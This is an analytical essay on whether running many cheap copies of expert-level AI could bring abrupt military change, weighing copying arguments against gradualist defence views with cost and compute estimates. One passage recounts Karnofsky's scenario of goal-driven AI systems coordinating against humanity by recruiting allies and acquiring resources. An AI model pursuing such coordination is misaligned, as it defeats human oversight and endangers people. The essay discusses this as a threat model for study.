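# Cheap copies of expert-level AI and sudden military change

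## What it means to copy a trained AI system, and who drew military conclusions from it

According to the copying argument, a developer spends a great deal to produce an AI system once, and can then run many copies of it on the same computers. On the day the system can do the work of a skilled hacker, intelligence analyst or weapons engineer, its owner gains thousands of such workers at once. Some analysts conclude that steady technical progress could end in abrupt military change. Others, many of them in defence research, expect slow change because of what AI has done for armed forces so far.

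### Training, running and copying a model

The systems at issue are mostly large language models. Each is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any input. To train one, the developer starts with random weights, feeds in text, measures how badly the model predicts what comes next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Later rounds reward the model for completing tasks, such as writing a program that passes its tests. Training the largest models uses tens of thousands of specialised chips for months.

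Inference means running the finished model, with its weights fixed. Software splits the input into tokens, each a short word or part of one. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software adds one token to the end of the text and repeats the process. Developers charge for inference by the token. To make an agent, they run the model in a loop with tools such as a code editor or a browser. The model writes a command, and a program executes it and adds the result to the text, which the model uses for the next step. An agent can run for hours or days.

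A copy here means one running instance with its own task. One set of weights on one group of chips can serve many instances at once, so the operator can often add a copy without duplicating the weights. Each instance has its own instructions and its own record of what it has done. What an instance finds out doesn't ordinarily change the weights, so other copies benefit only if a person or program passes the finding on.

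Copying a trained model is much faster than hiring another expert. A state that wants a second person as good as its best finder of software flaws must locate someone with the aptitude, wait years while that person learns the trade, vet them for secret work and outbid private employers. If it needs a thousand such people, it must also accept less talented candidates as it recruits. With a model's weights and enough chips to run them, it can start a second copy, or a thousandth, within minutes, and each copy can do everything the first one could. The chips still cost money. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how the company's researchers use agents, put the median researcher's consumption in mid-August at more than $600 a day at list prices, and that of the heaviest tenth of users at more than $7,000.

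As of December 2026, AI agents can complete long technical jobs that are well specified, but they do much worse when success is hard to define. The best-known measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that grades tasks by how long people need for them, and its latest round appears in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. METR also had models design new tests of AI systems, but its staff considered none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's internal figures are similarly uneven. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*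 (2026), published in November, estimates that agents in October completed unaided 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Within that average, agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex code for inference, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. In the six months before OpenAI's September account, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed a human to step in at least once.

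### From copied minds to a "country of geniuses"

Economists and philosophers considered copyable minds long before language models did skilled work. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, asked in a 1994 essay what would follow if engineers could scan a human brain and run it as software. He focused on labour, predicting that employers would duplicate their best workers at will and that wages would fall towards the cost of the hardware. He later expanded the argument into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, listed easy duplication among the advantages of digital minds in *Superintelligence* (2014). He also asked whether the first project to build a very capable one might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. In his account, though, that advantage would come mainly from an intellect far above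 the human level, and less from the number of copies.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reversed that emphasis in 2022. He assumed a system that would arrive around 2036, be no smarter than people, and be able to do whatever a person could do working remotely from a computer. Using estimates of training and running costs from a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, he calculated that whoever trained the system could then use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treated it as a starting figure, since the copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run themselves more cheaply.

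Readers of the essay soon objected that a developer who rents computers, or who spends the whole budget on training, has nothing left to run copies with. The natural reply is that backers who paid for a speculative training run would pay as much again to use a system that worked. That seems right for a company with a proven product, and more so for a state that thinks its security is at stake, but it means that running many copies requires a second large purchase.

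Karnofsky worried that AI systems with goals of their own might combine against humanity, not that one state might gain an advantage over another. Two of the objections he answered carry different weight when a government owns the copies. One was that software has no body. He replied that AI systems could recruit human allies, operate machines remotely and buy what they needed. A government already has soldiers, factories and weapons, so the objection loses much of its force. The other was that many companies and countries would have AI, and that each would hold the others in check. He answered that the systems might all coordinate against people, but a defence ministry cannot rely on that answer, because its rivals' copies would be working for its rivals.

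In October 2024, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, brought the idea to a wide public with the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He used it in *Machines of Loving Grace* to summarize what he called "powerful AI", a system that would surpass a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and work on tasks for days or weeks without supervision. The computers used to train it could run millions of instances, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the instances could work separately or together. The copying argument requires a much less capable system, since one that matched a competent professional in a single trade would already give its owner a workforce in that trade.

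Amodei was careful about what such a country could do. He proposed considering the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning the extra results that come from extra thinking when everything else stays the same. He gave the example of an air force that has run out of planes and so gains little by hiring pilots. He named several things that can limit results even when intelligence is plentiful, including data, people's willingness to change their habits, and the speed of physical processes such as running experiments and building hardware. He expected these limits to be strict at first and to loosen as intelligence was used to find ways around them. He then argued in some detail that returns are high in biology, partly because a few researchers, often the same ones repeatedly, make the most important discoveries. He offered no such analysis for war, but recommended that a coalition of democracies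 use a lead in AI to achieve military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that joined it.

In January 2026, Amodei used the phrase again in *The Adolescence of Technology*, this time to describe a security problem. He asked readers to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared somewhere in the world around 2027 and could take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. He said a major state's national security adviser should worry about whether this new country was hostile and who owned it. If one state's military controlled it and no one else had an equivalent, he could not see how others would defend themselves, and he compared the contest to a war between humans and mice. He was unsure that even nuclear deterrence would hold, since such a system might find ways to detect missile submarines or disrupt the satellites that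 watch for launches. Press coverage also emphasized security. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) opened a *Fortune* article with the warning that this could be the most serious national security threat in a century.

Amodei has a commercial stake in being believed about the power of AI, and his company supplies the US defence and intelligence communities. He also hedged, writing that nothing in the essay should convey certainty or even likelihood. The more important weakness here is that his thought experiment assumes a sudden arrival, since the country of geniuses simply materialises. Elsewhere in the essay he described a smooth rise in AI's abilities over a decade, which would give the adviser years to watch a smaller and less intelligent country grow. The thought experiment doesn't explain how a steady rise would produce a sudden arrival.

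### The case for gradual change

Defence analysts commonly use the idea of a revolution in military affairs to judge whether a technology has transformed war. Such a revolution combines new ways of fighting with new kinds of organisation, usually supported by a technology, and makes the older ways obsolete. Soviet theorists developed the idea in the 1980s, when they feared that American sensors and precision weapons would cancel the Soviet advantage in numbers. Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, adapted it into a general tool. Owen Daniels, a fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied it to AI in December 2022, three weeks after the release of ChatGPT.

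In *The AI “Revolution in Military Affairs”*, Daniels (2022) looked for four components of such a revolution in the United States and China. He found that the technology was advancing fast but unevenly. AI systems worked poorly outside the conditions they were trained in, and adversaries could fool them. Militaries had begun to use AI in maintenance, logistics, cyber operations and decision support, though most of the prominent programmes were young. He saw little sign of new operational concepts, and neither country had reorganised its forces around AI. He concluded that the next decade or so might bring evolutionary change, such as faster links between sensors and weapons. In his longer study, *The “AI RMA”*, he likewise judged that near-term AI was more likely to complete the revolution in sensors and precision strike than to begin another.

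Daniels's best historical evidence is the aircraft carrier. Before the Second World War, the American and Japanese navies both had advanced carriers and aircraft. In his telling, the Americans gained a decisive advantage from how they organised and used them, and having the technology mattered little by itself.

Writers with newer evidence have often agreed with him. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* holds that drones have brought evolutionary change to the battlefield in Ukraine. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team behind the first US policy on autonomous weapons, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AI would take over more of the thinking in war, but that it might take several decades for fighting to become too fast for humans. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, expect AI to reorder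 national power but say this may take longer than enthusiasts claim.

Some disagree even on the present evidence. Zagorodnyuk (2026), in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, sees the war in Ukraine as already changing doctrine. But whichever side is right, the war has tested cheap aircraft and the people who fly them, and it provides little evidence of what a state could do with ten thousand additional weapons engineers.

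### What the two sides disagree about

Most of the gradualists are describing systems that still need experts beside them, while the copying argument concerns systems that can replace those experts. Both can be right about the systems they have in mind, but they disagree about whether the military effect of AI below expert level indicates how large the effect will be at expert level and how quickly it will come. In ChinaTalk's podcast discussion *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, one speaker said that the relation between how advanced a country's AI is and the security returns it brings is not yet clear and may not be linear. Proponents of the copying argument have a specific reason to expect that it won't be. While each copy needs an expert to direct and correct it, the supply of experts limits total output, but once copies no longer need that help, the limit becomes the supply of chips.

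The systems Daniels examined in 2022 were brittle and performed poorly in changing conditions. A system that can replace a trained person in some job has, by definition, largely overcome these faults in that job, so this part of his evidence no longer applies to it. His point about organisation still applies, because someone must work out new ways to fight and rearrange units and careers to suit. Nothing in the carrier story suggests that better equipment would have done this for the Japanese navy. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, gives another reason for doubt that does not depend on how capable the models are. He argues that commercial AI succeeds under favourable institutional conditions, which war may not provide. If he is right, a model could match an expert in an office and still perform poorly in a military campaign.

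Some military writers expect the opposite. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Marine Corps University Press), Zweibelson (2026) forecasts an "immediate and total disruption" of strategic thought from AI that exceeds human ability, and expects such AI within a decade. The forecast concerns AI well past expert level, so it is bolder than the copying argument and harder to test.

The dispute is also harder to settle if there is no single threshold to cross. OpenAI's success rates differ more than threefold between two kinds of work in one company, and agents might pass expert level at finding software flaws years before they pass it at judging an adversary's intentions. An owner would then receive many smaller windfalls over time, some of which may have already arrived. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, makes a related argument in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*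 that it is a strategic error to wait for a "messianic" general AI while neglecting the "spiky" breakthroughs that exist now.

AI research comes closest to a direct test, because agents there already work more hours than people. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. OpenAI believes this has meaningfully accelerated its research, but does not expect overall progress to keep pace with such measures. As agents take over some tasks, the tasks they cannot do take up more of the researchers' time and determine the overall pace of research.

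## How gradual progress could produce a sudden military change

A change is sudden only relative to an earlier trend. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, worked out a way to measure suddenness while collecting historical cases of abrupt technological progress. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as progress far above what the past trend would predict, and measures its size by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a quantity was 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention now raises it to 800. The extra 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group counts 10 to 100 years as moderate and anything longer as large.

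Large jumps have happened, but not often. Among 38 trends, AI Impacts found ten events that clearly advanced some measure by more than a century of progress at its earlier rate. It had picked trends where it expected to find jumps, so ordinary technologies probably have fewer. Nuclear weapons advanced the energy released per unit of weight by about 7,000 years of earlier progress, but they didn't clearly make explosive energy cheaper. The evidence on cost is weaker. Across the wider data, jumps of at least ten years appeared in 13 of 16 measures of a single product feature, such as ship size, but in only 2 of 6 measures of how well a product did its job, and none of those six had a jump of a century. Six measures is a small sample, but winning a war is more like doing a job well than having a particular feature, so the record gives some reason to doubt that a large technical advance will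 bring an equally large military one.

The size of a jump in AI depends heavily on what one counts. The number of AI systems that can replace a weapons engineer starts at zero, so by this method the first one would represent infinitely many years of progress, as would the first of anything. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* therefore treats such cases separately, using the example of the first scooter of a particular brand. A better quantity is the amount of skilled work that a state can get done in a day using both people and machines, because that was above zero before AI. The size of the jump also depends on the assumed shape of the old trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was some 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead on a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster.

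### Capability, supply and military outcome

"Sudden progress in AI" can mean a jump in what one model can do, in how much skilled work its owner can obtain, or in what the owner's forces can achieve against an enemy. The copying argument depends on jumps in the supply of work and in military outcomes, but it is compatible with a smooth rise in model capability, which is the usual pattern. For example, the ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018.

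Progress in language models has been a little less regular. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that it had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures. Two straight lines fitted those three best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and one for other models. The reasoning models began with a single jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. How large such a jump looks depends on the scale. METR's scale is the length of task a model can finish. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 of these tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for a model than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A chart of task length can therefore show a leap when the models have improved only a little.

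Supply can jump even while capability rises smoothly, because owners decide when to buy AI work. A sensible owner with enough staff buys none while it costs more than a person's work, but may move a whole budget to it within weeks once it becomes cheaper.

Military outcomes could also change suddenly without a large increase in the number of copies. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with senior national security figures, gives an example from planning. It measures a planner's depth by how many successive decisions ahead the planner can reliably evaluate. Some moves in war are traps that look attractive at first and cause harm only several decisions later. The paper cites the rearrangement of supply lines as a classic case. If the harm appears at the eighth decision, a side that can look seven ahead will walk into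 the trap, and an opponent that can look nine ahead can set it on purpose. One or two more steps of foresight can then change who wins. The example is theoretical, and nobody has shown that real campaigns contain many traps of this kind.

More output from AI may also leave military power unchanged. Pruet and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the United States had more than five million chips dedicated to AI, enough to produce several times as much text in a day as there is in all the books ever written. Yet they saw no sign that output on this scale had changed the foundations of national power. They thought the models might not be good enough yet, or that nobody had found the right way to use them.

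### The five premises

The argument from cheap copies to sudden military change rests on five premises:

1. A system reaches the expert threshold in a skill that matters for war. It does the work well enough and cheaply enough to stand in for a trained person.
2. Copies are cheap. The owner has the chips and the money to run thousands of them soon after the first.
3. Their work adds up. A thousand copies achieve far more than one does, which would be false if they all made the same mistakes or had to wait for one another.
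4. Skilled thinking is what limits military effect. If a force is short of shells, aircraft or trained crews, more analysts and engineers will do little for it.
5. Rivals cannot respond in time, either by running copies of their own or by changing what they defend and how.

If the first three premises hold, the supply of skilled work jumps. A jump in military outcomes also requires the other two, and all five must hold for the same skill. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, should give all five together about a 33% chance. But there are many military skills, and a surprise requires the argument to hold for only one of them.

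More skilled thinking may not be enough. Richard Danzig, the former Navy Secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well the armed forces absorb it. He compared an unprepared force to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. A staff that cannot act on what its analysts already produce would gain nothing from a thousand times as much.

### What an accepted result costs

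The first two premises concern price as well as skill. A simple example with invented figures shows how they combine.

An expert costs $1,000 a day and produces one usable result a day. An AI attempt at the same task costs $20. An expert can check ten attempts a day, so each check costs $100 and each checked attempt costs $120. If a share p of attempts succeed, each success takes 1/p attempts on average and so costs 120/p dollars. This falls below the expert's $1,000 once p passes 12%, when the system still fails on nearly nine attempts in ten.

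At p = 15%, fifty experts who stop doing the work themselves and only check the AI's attempts can review 500 a day and accept 75, where they used to produce 50 results. The attempts add $10,000 to a daily wage bill of $50,000. An owner who cannot find more experts therefore gets 50% more results. An owner who can find them could have spent the $10,000 on ten more experts and produced 60 results a day, so using the AI instead yields 25% more.

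Now suppose a machine can check each attempt at no cost. The cost per accepted result drops to $20/p, so AI matches the expert's price at p = 2% and is cheaper at any higher rate. At p = 15%, $1 million a day buys 50,000 attempts and 7,500 accepted results.

| Success rate p | Cost per result, expert checks | Results a day from fifty experts who only check | Cost per result, free automatic check | Results a day from $1 million, free automatic check |
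|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $6,000 | 10 | $1,000 | 1,000 |
| 12% | $1,000 | 60 | $167 | 6,000 |
| 15% | $800 | 75 | $133 | 7,500 |
| 50% | $240 | 250 | $40 | 25,000 |
| 100% | $120 | 500 | $20 | 50,000 |

The threshold therefore depends as much on how results are checked as on whether the system matches an expert. A system that succeeds on 5% of attempts is worth its cost if a machine can test the results, but not if a person must.

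At a fixed level of spending, output in the table rises in proportion to p. It jumps when the owner starts to spend. An agency with fifty experts and $1 million a day would go from 50 results to more than 1,000 if it started spending at p = 2%. If it waited until p reached 15%, it would go from 50 to 7,500 or more. An owner that experiments from the start would see a smoother rise than one that waits, but either rise would surprise a rival that wasn't watching.

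The size of the jump also depends on the budget and on how results are checked. However good the system becomes, fifty experts cannot accept more than 500 results a day unless they check faster, whereas with an automatic check, output is limited only by money and the chips it can buy. If the agency had been adding two experts a year, a rise from 50 results a day to 75 would equal about 12 years of past growth, which barely counts as moderate on AI Impacts' scale, but a rise to 7,500 would equal more than 3,700 years. If its staff had instead been growing by 4% a year, compounded, the two figures would be about 10 and 128 years.

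The example assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, although copies of one model often repeat the same mistake. It also assumes that checks never fail. Suppose instead that the automatic check wrongly passes one bad attempt in a hundred. At p = 2%, 10,000 attempts yield 200 good results and 98 bad ones that pass the check, so about a third of the accepted results are wrong. At p = 50%, about 1% are wrong. The automatic check is therefore least reliable at low success rates, where it seems to bring the threshold forward most.

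Mathematics has a real example of both kinds of checking. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) describes OpenAI's October release of results from an internal model, including many proofs in a formal version that a computer can verify. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others.

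### When a small improvement reorganises the work

Most skilled work consists of several steps, and an owner can choose which steps to check. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a firm that must complete every step to produce anything. The firm can let AI carry out several steps in a row and have a person check only the last, so each run needs one check however many steps it contains.

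At the invented prices of $20 per attempt and $100 per check, a product that needs three steps, each with success rate p, costs 3 × $120/p if an expert checks every step. If an expert checks only at the end, one run costs $160 for three attempts and one check, but all three steps must succeed, so the product costs $160/p³. Checking only at the end becomes cheaper once p passes two-thirds. At that point both methods cost $540, so switching doesn't change the price, but it cuts the average number of checks per product from 4.5 to about 3.4. Fifty experts who could accept 111 products a day can then accept 148.

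A slight improvement in an AI model can therefore greatly change who does what, even while costs fall smoothly. Below the threshold, improvements may change very little, which Demirer and colleagues suggest is especially likely early in adoption. They also found that the steps firms now give to AI tend to sit next to one another, as their theory predicts, and that firms give AI less of the work when the steps it does well are scattered through the process. These findings support the idea that firms save on checking by grouping steps. They don't show that any firm switched abruptly, and the data come from civilian occupations and business processes.

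Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, also derive abrupt workforce changes from a model of costs. Their result depends on the explicit assumption that the cost of more capable AI grows no faster than the cost of more skilled people. Their treatment of risk is the part that applies best to armed forces. In their model, an organisation compares people with AI on cost plus expected losses from failure, so two organisations with the same system and the same prices can reach opposite decisions. Because a mistaken target does more harm than a mistaken advertisement, a military staff may sensibly wait for a much higher success rate than a company would, though it may also accept a lower one if it is losing a war.

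### Skills cross the threshold at different times

Each skill has its own threshold. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses the word "jagged" for models that perform like experts on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. If such models cross the threshold in enough skills over enough years, the separate sudden gains would add up to something much like steady growth.

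The best figures from inside one profession come from OpenAI's November report, which estimated how often coding agents completed its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate doubled on tasks that take a person two to four hours and rose from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise could be due to its researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to delegate.

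Skills with very different success rates can be on the same side of the threshold. At the invented prices above, a result would cost $152 at the agents' 79% success rate for checking on training runs and $480 at their 25% rate for inference code, both well below the expert's $1,000. The longer tasks would have been barely worth delegating in March, at $923, and clearly worth it in October, at $343. So agents could become cheaper than experts at many of a profession's tasks within a year, even if their success rates on those tasks stayed far apart. In practice, longer attempts would cost more, since they use more tokens and need longer checks. By October the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 of agent work a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using $23,000.

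OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was four in every ten members of their team. Taken literally, this means six people with agents do as much work as ten without, so the agents add about two-thirds of a person's work to each researcher's own. According to The Rundown AI, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. By this estimate, it takes eight or nine days of agent time to match one day of a researcher's work. The survey question was hypothetical and the calculation is crude, but it shows how far the number of running agents can exceed the amount of expert work they replace.

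Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the popular forecasts have missed this gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models finish 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length that extrapolations from benchmarks imply. The extrapolation gives 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September, which is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI (about twelve minutes of human work) and 177 times his estimate for Google (about nine minutes). Both sets of figures can be right, because a benchmark contains clearly specified tasks that a machine can grade, while staff give their agents vaguer jobs. An 80% success rate may also be the wrong standard for the copying argument. Twelve minutes is a severe limit if nobody checks the work, but if a machine can check it, a 15% success rate on a much longer task can be enough.

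Automatic checks also help models learn a skill. Rewarding success in training works best when a program can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded. That is why gains have been largest in coding and mathematics, while judgment, such as choosing a research direction, has lagged, as Newsroom America reported. The same checks then lower the cost of every result the trained system produces. The skills that cross the threshold first are therefore likely to jump the most when they do, and a slow average across all military work could hide a few very fast changes. Judgment is improving too. METR's staff rated recent models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests of AI systems, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

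Unevenness within a job, unlike unevenness between jobs, can make the gains arrive suddenly. Suppose that agents take over a share s of the hours in a job, without using any human time, and people do the rest. Each person's output can then rise by a factor of 1/(1 − s), which is 2 when agents do half the work, 10 when they do 90% and 100 when they do 99%. If the share started at 50% and rose by ten percentage points a year, output would rise in four years from two to ten times what people could produce without agents. In the fifth year agents would do everything, and output would be limited by chips instead of people. The agents' weakest skill in a job holds back the gains from all the others, so those gains arrive together when it improves. This is the best reply to the claim that jaggedness must make the change gradual. The reply fails if the last few per cent of a job are much harder than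 the rest, and OpenAI researchers' complaints about their agents' judgment suggest that they may be.

Measurements from Anthropic put the field early on this curve. By the company's own index, its model Claude led under 1% of its AI research and development in February and 26% in August. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the index relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If the work Claude led took no human time, a 26% share would raise output per person by about a third. METR's outside assessment, also summarised by The Rundown AI, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (range 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, though it had no controlled experiment to confirm this.

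A year at 1.9 times the old pace adds about eleven months of extra progress, far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity. But ten years of past progress is an enormous amount in AI and much less in fields where designs change slowly. Extra engineering that could go unnoticed at a software company could equal decades of past progress in torpedo design.

### Gradual, abrupt and "spiky" AI

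Pruet and colleagues describe three ways AI's abilities might respond to more resources. In the gradual case, they improve gently as resources increase, a view associated with people who regard AI as a "normal technology". In the abrupt case, they improve suddenly at some level of resources, so a small lead could become decisive. "Spiky" AI falls between these two cases, with extraordinary abilities in narrow areas. The paper's example is the rapid improvement in cybersecurity.

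The authors imagine two states, one leading in AI and the other permanently behind. If the benefits of AI come gradually, the trailing state can tolerate its position and has little reason to attack. If they come abruptly, it has a stronger incentive to strike first. The trailing state must act on what it expects, so uncertainty about which case is true can itself be dangerous.

These cases describe capability, but the cost example shows that the supply of work can grow differently. Even in the gradual case, supply can jump once a result costs less than the owner would pay an expert for it. The evidence from OpenAI and METR best fits spiky AI, with large gains where machines can check the work and smaller ones elsewhere. But Pruet and colleagues point out that marked improvements in mathematics, coding, writing and other tasks have tended to come at the same time. If this continues, they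 expect the developer that reaches one important threshold first to be first to reach many others. Even a series of separate jumps could then favour one country repeatedly.

How quickly supply jumps after a threshold is crossed depends on whether the computers are ready. Pruet and colleagues propose that analysts track "Compute Mobilization Latency", the time between a government's decision to use computing power for a national purpose and having that capacity running. They warn that a country with a lot of computing power spread among many owners might be slower in a crisis than an adversary that has less but has already connected it to its military and intelligence services. In the invented example, the agency would take a week to go from 50 results a day to 7,500 if it already controlled the chips. If it had to order them and build a data centre, the increase would take years, and a rival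 could observe the construction.

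## How many copies can be run, and at what cost

How many copies the agency in the last example could run depends on how many calculations its chips perform each second, how many the model needs for one token, and how many tokens a second each copy has to produce:

copies = usable operations per second ÷ operations per token ÷ tokens per second per copy

If a model needs 4 × 10¹¹ operations for each token and a chip delivers 3 × 10¹⁴ usable operations a second, the chip produces 750 tokens a second. If each copy works at 50 tokens a second, which is much faster than anyone reads, one chip runs 15 copies and 100,000 chips run 1.5 million.

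These inputs are realistic for 2025. In October of that year, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that GPT-5 needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token. It also put OpenAI's stock of chips for running models at the equivalent of 480,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing). Together they performed about 10²⁵ useful operations a day, or 2.4 × 10¹⁴ a second per H100. Those figures reflect Epoch's assumption that chips running a model reach only 5 to 30% of their rated speed. Across Epoch's range for operations per token, the 100,000 chips in the example would run between 1 million and 6 million copies.

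### Why memory lowers the number

Chips running a language model spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains why with the example of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. Before the rack can produce the next token, it must move all the weights, about 500 gigabytes, from memory to the processors. This takes a little under a thousandth of a second whether the rack is running one copy or several hundred, so operators run many copies in step and use each transfer for all of them.

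But each copy has its own cache, a stored record of the text in its task, and the rack must read all of it for every new token. After 8,500 tokens the cache holds about 0.28 gigabytes, so the caches of 1,800 copies add up to as much data as the weights. After 128,000 tokens, a length that programming sessions can exceed, each cache holds more than 4 gigabytes, and the caches of 120 copies are enough to match the weights. The model must also process the text each copy reads, and the simple formula leaves out that work.

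The number of copies that can run at once depends heavily on how much text each one has to read. Epoch estimates that the world had 3.4 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at the end of 2025, and it calculated what they could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6. If each request contained 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write, the chips could write 20 billion tokens a second, enough for 400 million copies at 50 tokens a second each. With 128,000 tokens to read, they could write only 500 million tokens a second, enough for 10 million copies. Epoch treated every request as new, but an agent can keep its cache from one step to the next, so the real difference is probably less than fortyfold. Still, expert work tends to involve long documents and large bodies of code, which puts it nearer the lower figure.

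Memory supply also limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected shipments of the fast memory these chips need to estimate how many could be made from 2025 to 2027. They estimated that those chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on a cheaper one.

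### From copies to workers

An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, so by hours alone, Li and Bye equate their top-model agents with 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. But hours are a poor measure of work, and estimates based on other measures vary widely.

In 2025, Epoch tried several ways of estimating how many human workers OpenAI's models could match. A person thinks at roughly 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so the roughly 19 trillion tokens that OpenAI's models were producing each day would equal the thinking of 80 million people. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, and at that rate the same output equals the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a rough figure for the human brain's gives about 100,000. Epoch settled on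 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

The same conversions apply to the 1.5 million copies in the example, each of which writes 4.3 million tokens a day if it never pauses. The last row uses the crude estimate from OpenAI's staff survey that eight or nine agent workdays match one day of a researcher's work.

| What equals one expert workday | Experts matched by 1.5 million copies |
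|---|---|
| 240,000 tokens (speed of human thought) | 27 million |
| 800,000 tokens (GPT-5's low figure on software tasks) | 8.1 million |
| 8 million tokens (GPT-5's high figure) | 0.8 million |
| 8.5 eight-hour agent workdays (OpenAI's survey) | 0.5 million |

Every row applies only if the model can do the job. Epoch AI tested this on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and the best models scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November 2026 it repeated the exercise with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met its standard for an employee. A million copies that each complete 65% of an analyst's job aren't equivalent to 650,000 analysts, because somebody still has to do the remaining 35% of every job.

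### Ord's objection: expert work may need long reasoning

Large estimates of the number of copies, such as Karnofsky's, assume that a capable model is cheap to run once it has been trained. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks this may be wrong for the first systems that reach expert level.

Developers have found that they can improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason for longer. According to research cited in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), using ten times as much computing at the time of use often helps as much as using three to ten times as much in the first stage of training. The developer pays for training once, but the model's owner pays for the longer reasoning on every task.

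If expert performance takes a hundred times as much inference as estimates like Karnofsky's assume, the chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once, and the 1.5 million copies in the example become 15,000. Ord adds that this is equivalent to all 1.5 million copies working a hundred times more slowly, since the human-equivalent work done each day is the same. Longer reasoning also fills each copy's cache, so the memory limit could reduce the number further.

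Cost also rises. In the earlier invented example, a hundredfold increase would raise the price of an attempt from $20 to $2,000, so the AI would cost more than the $1,000-a-day expert even if it never failed. Ord thinks there may be a period when human-level systems exist but cost more than people. If so, their owner couldn't use the profits from the first copies to rent chips to run more, and researchers and governments would have time to examine the systems before they had large effects. Stealing a model's weights would also be worth less, because the thief would still have to pay to run it.

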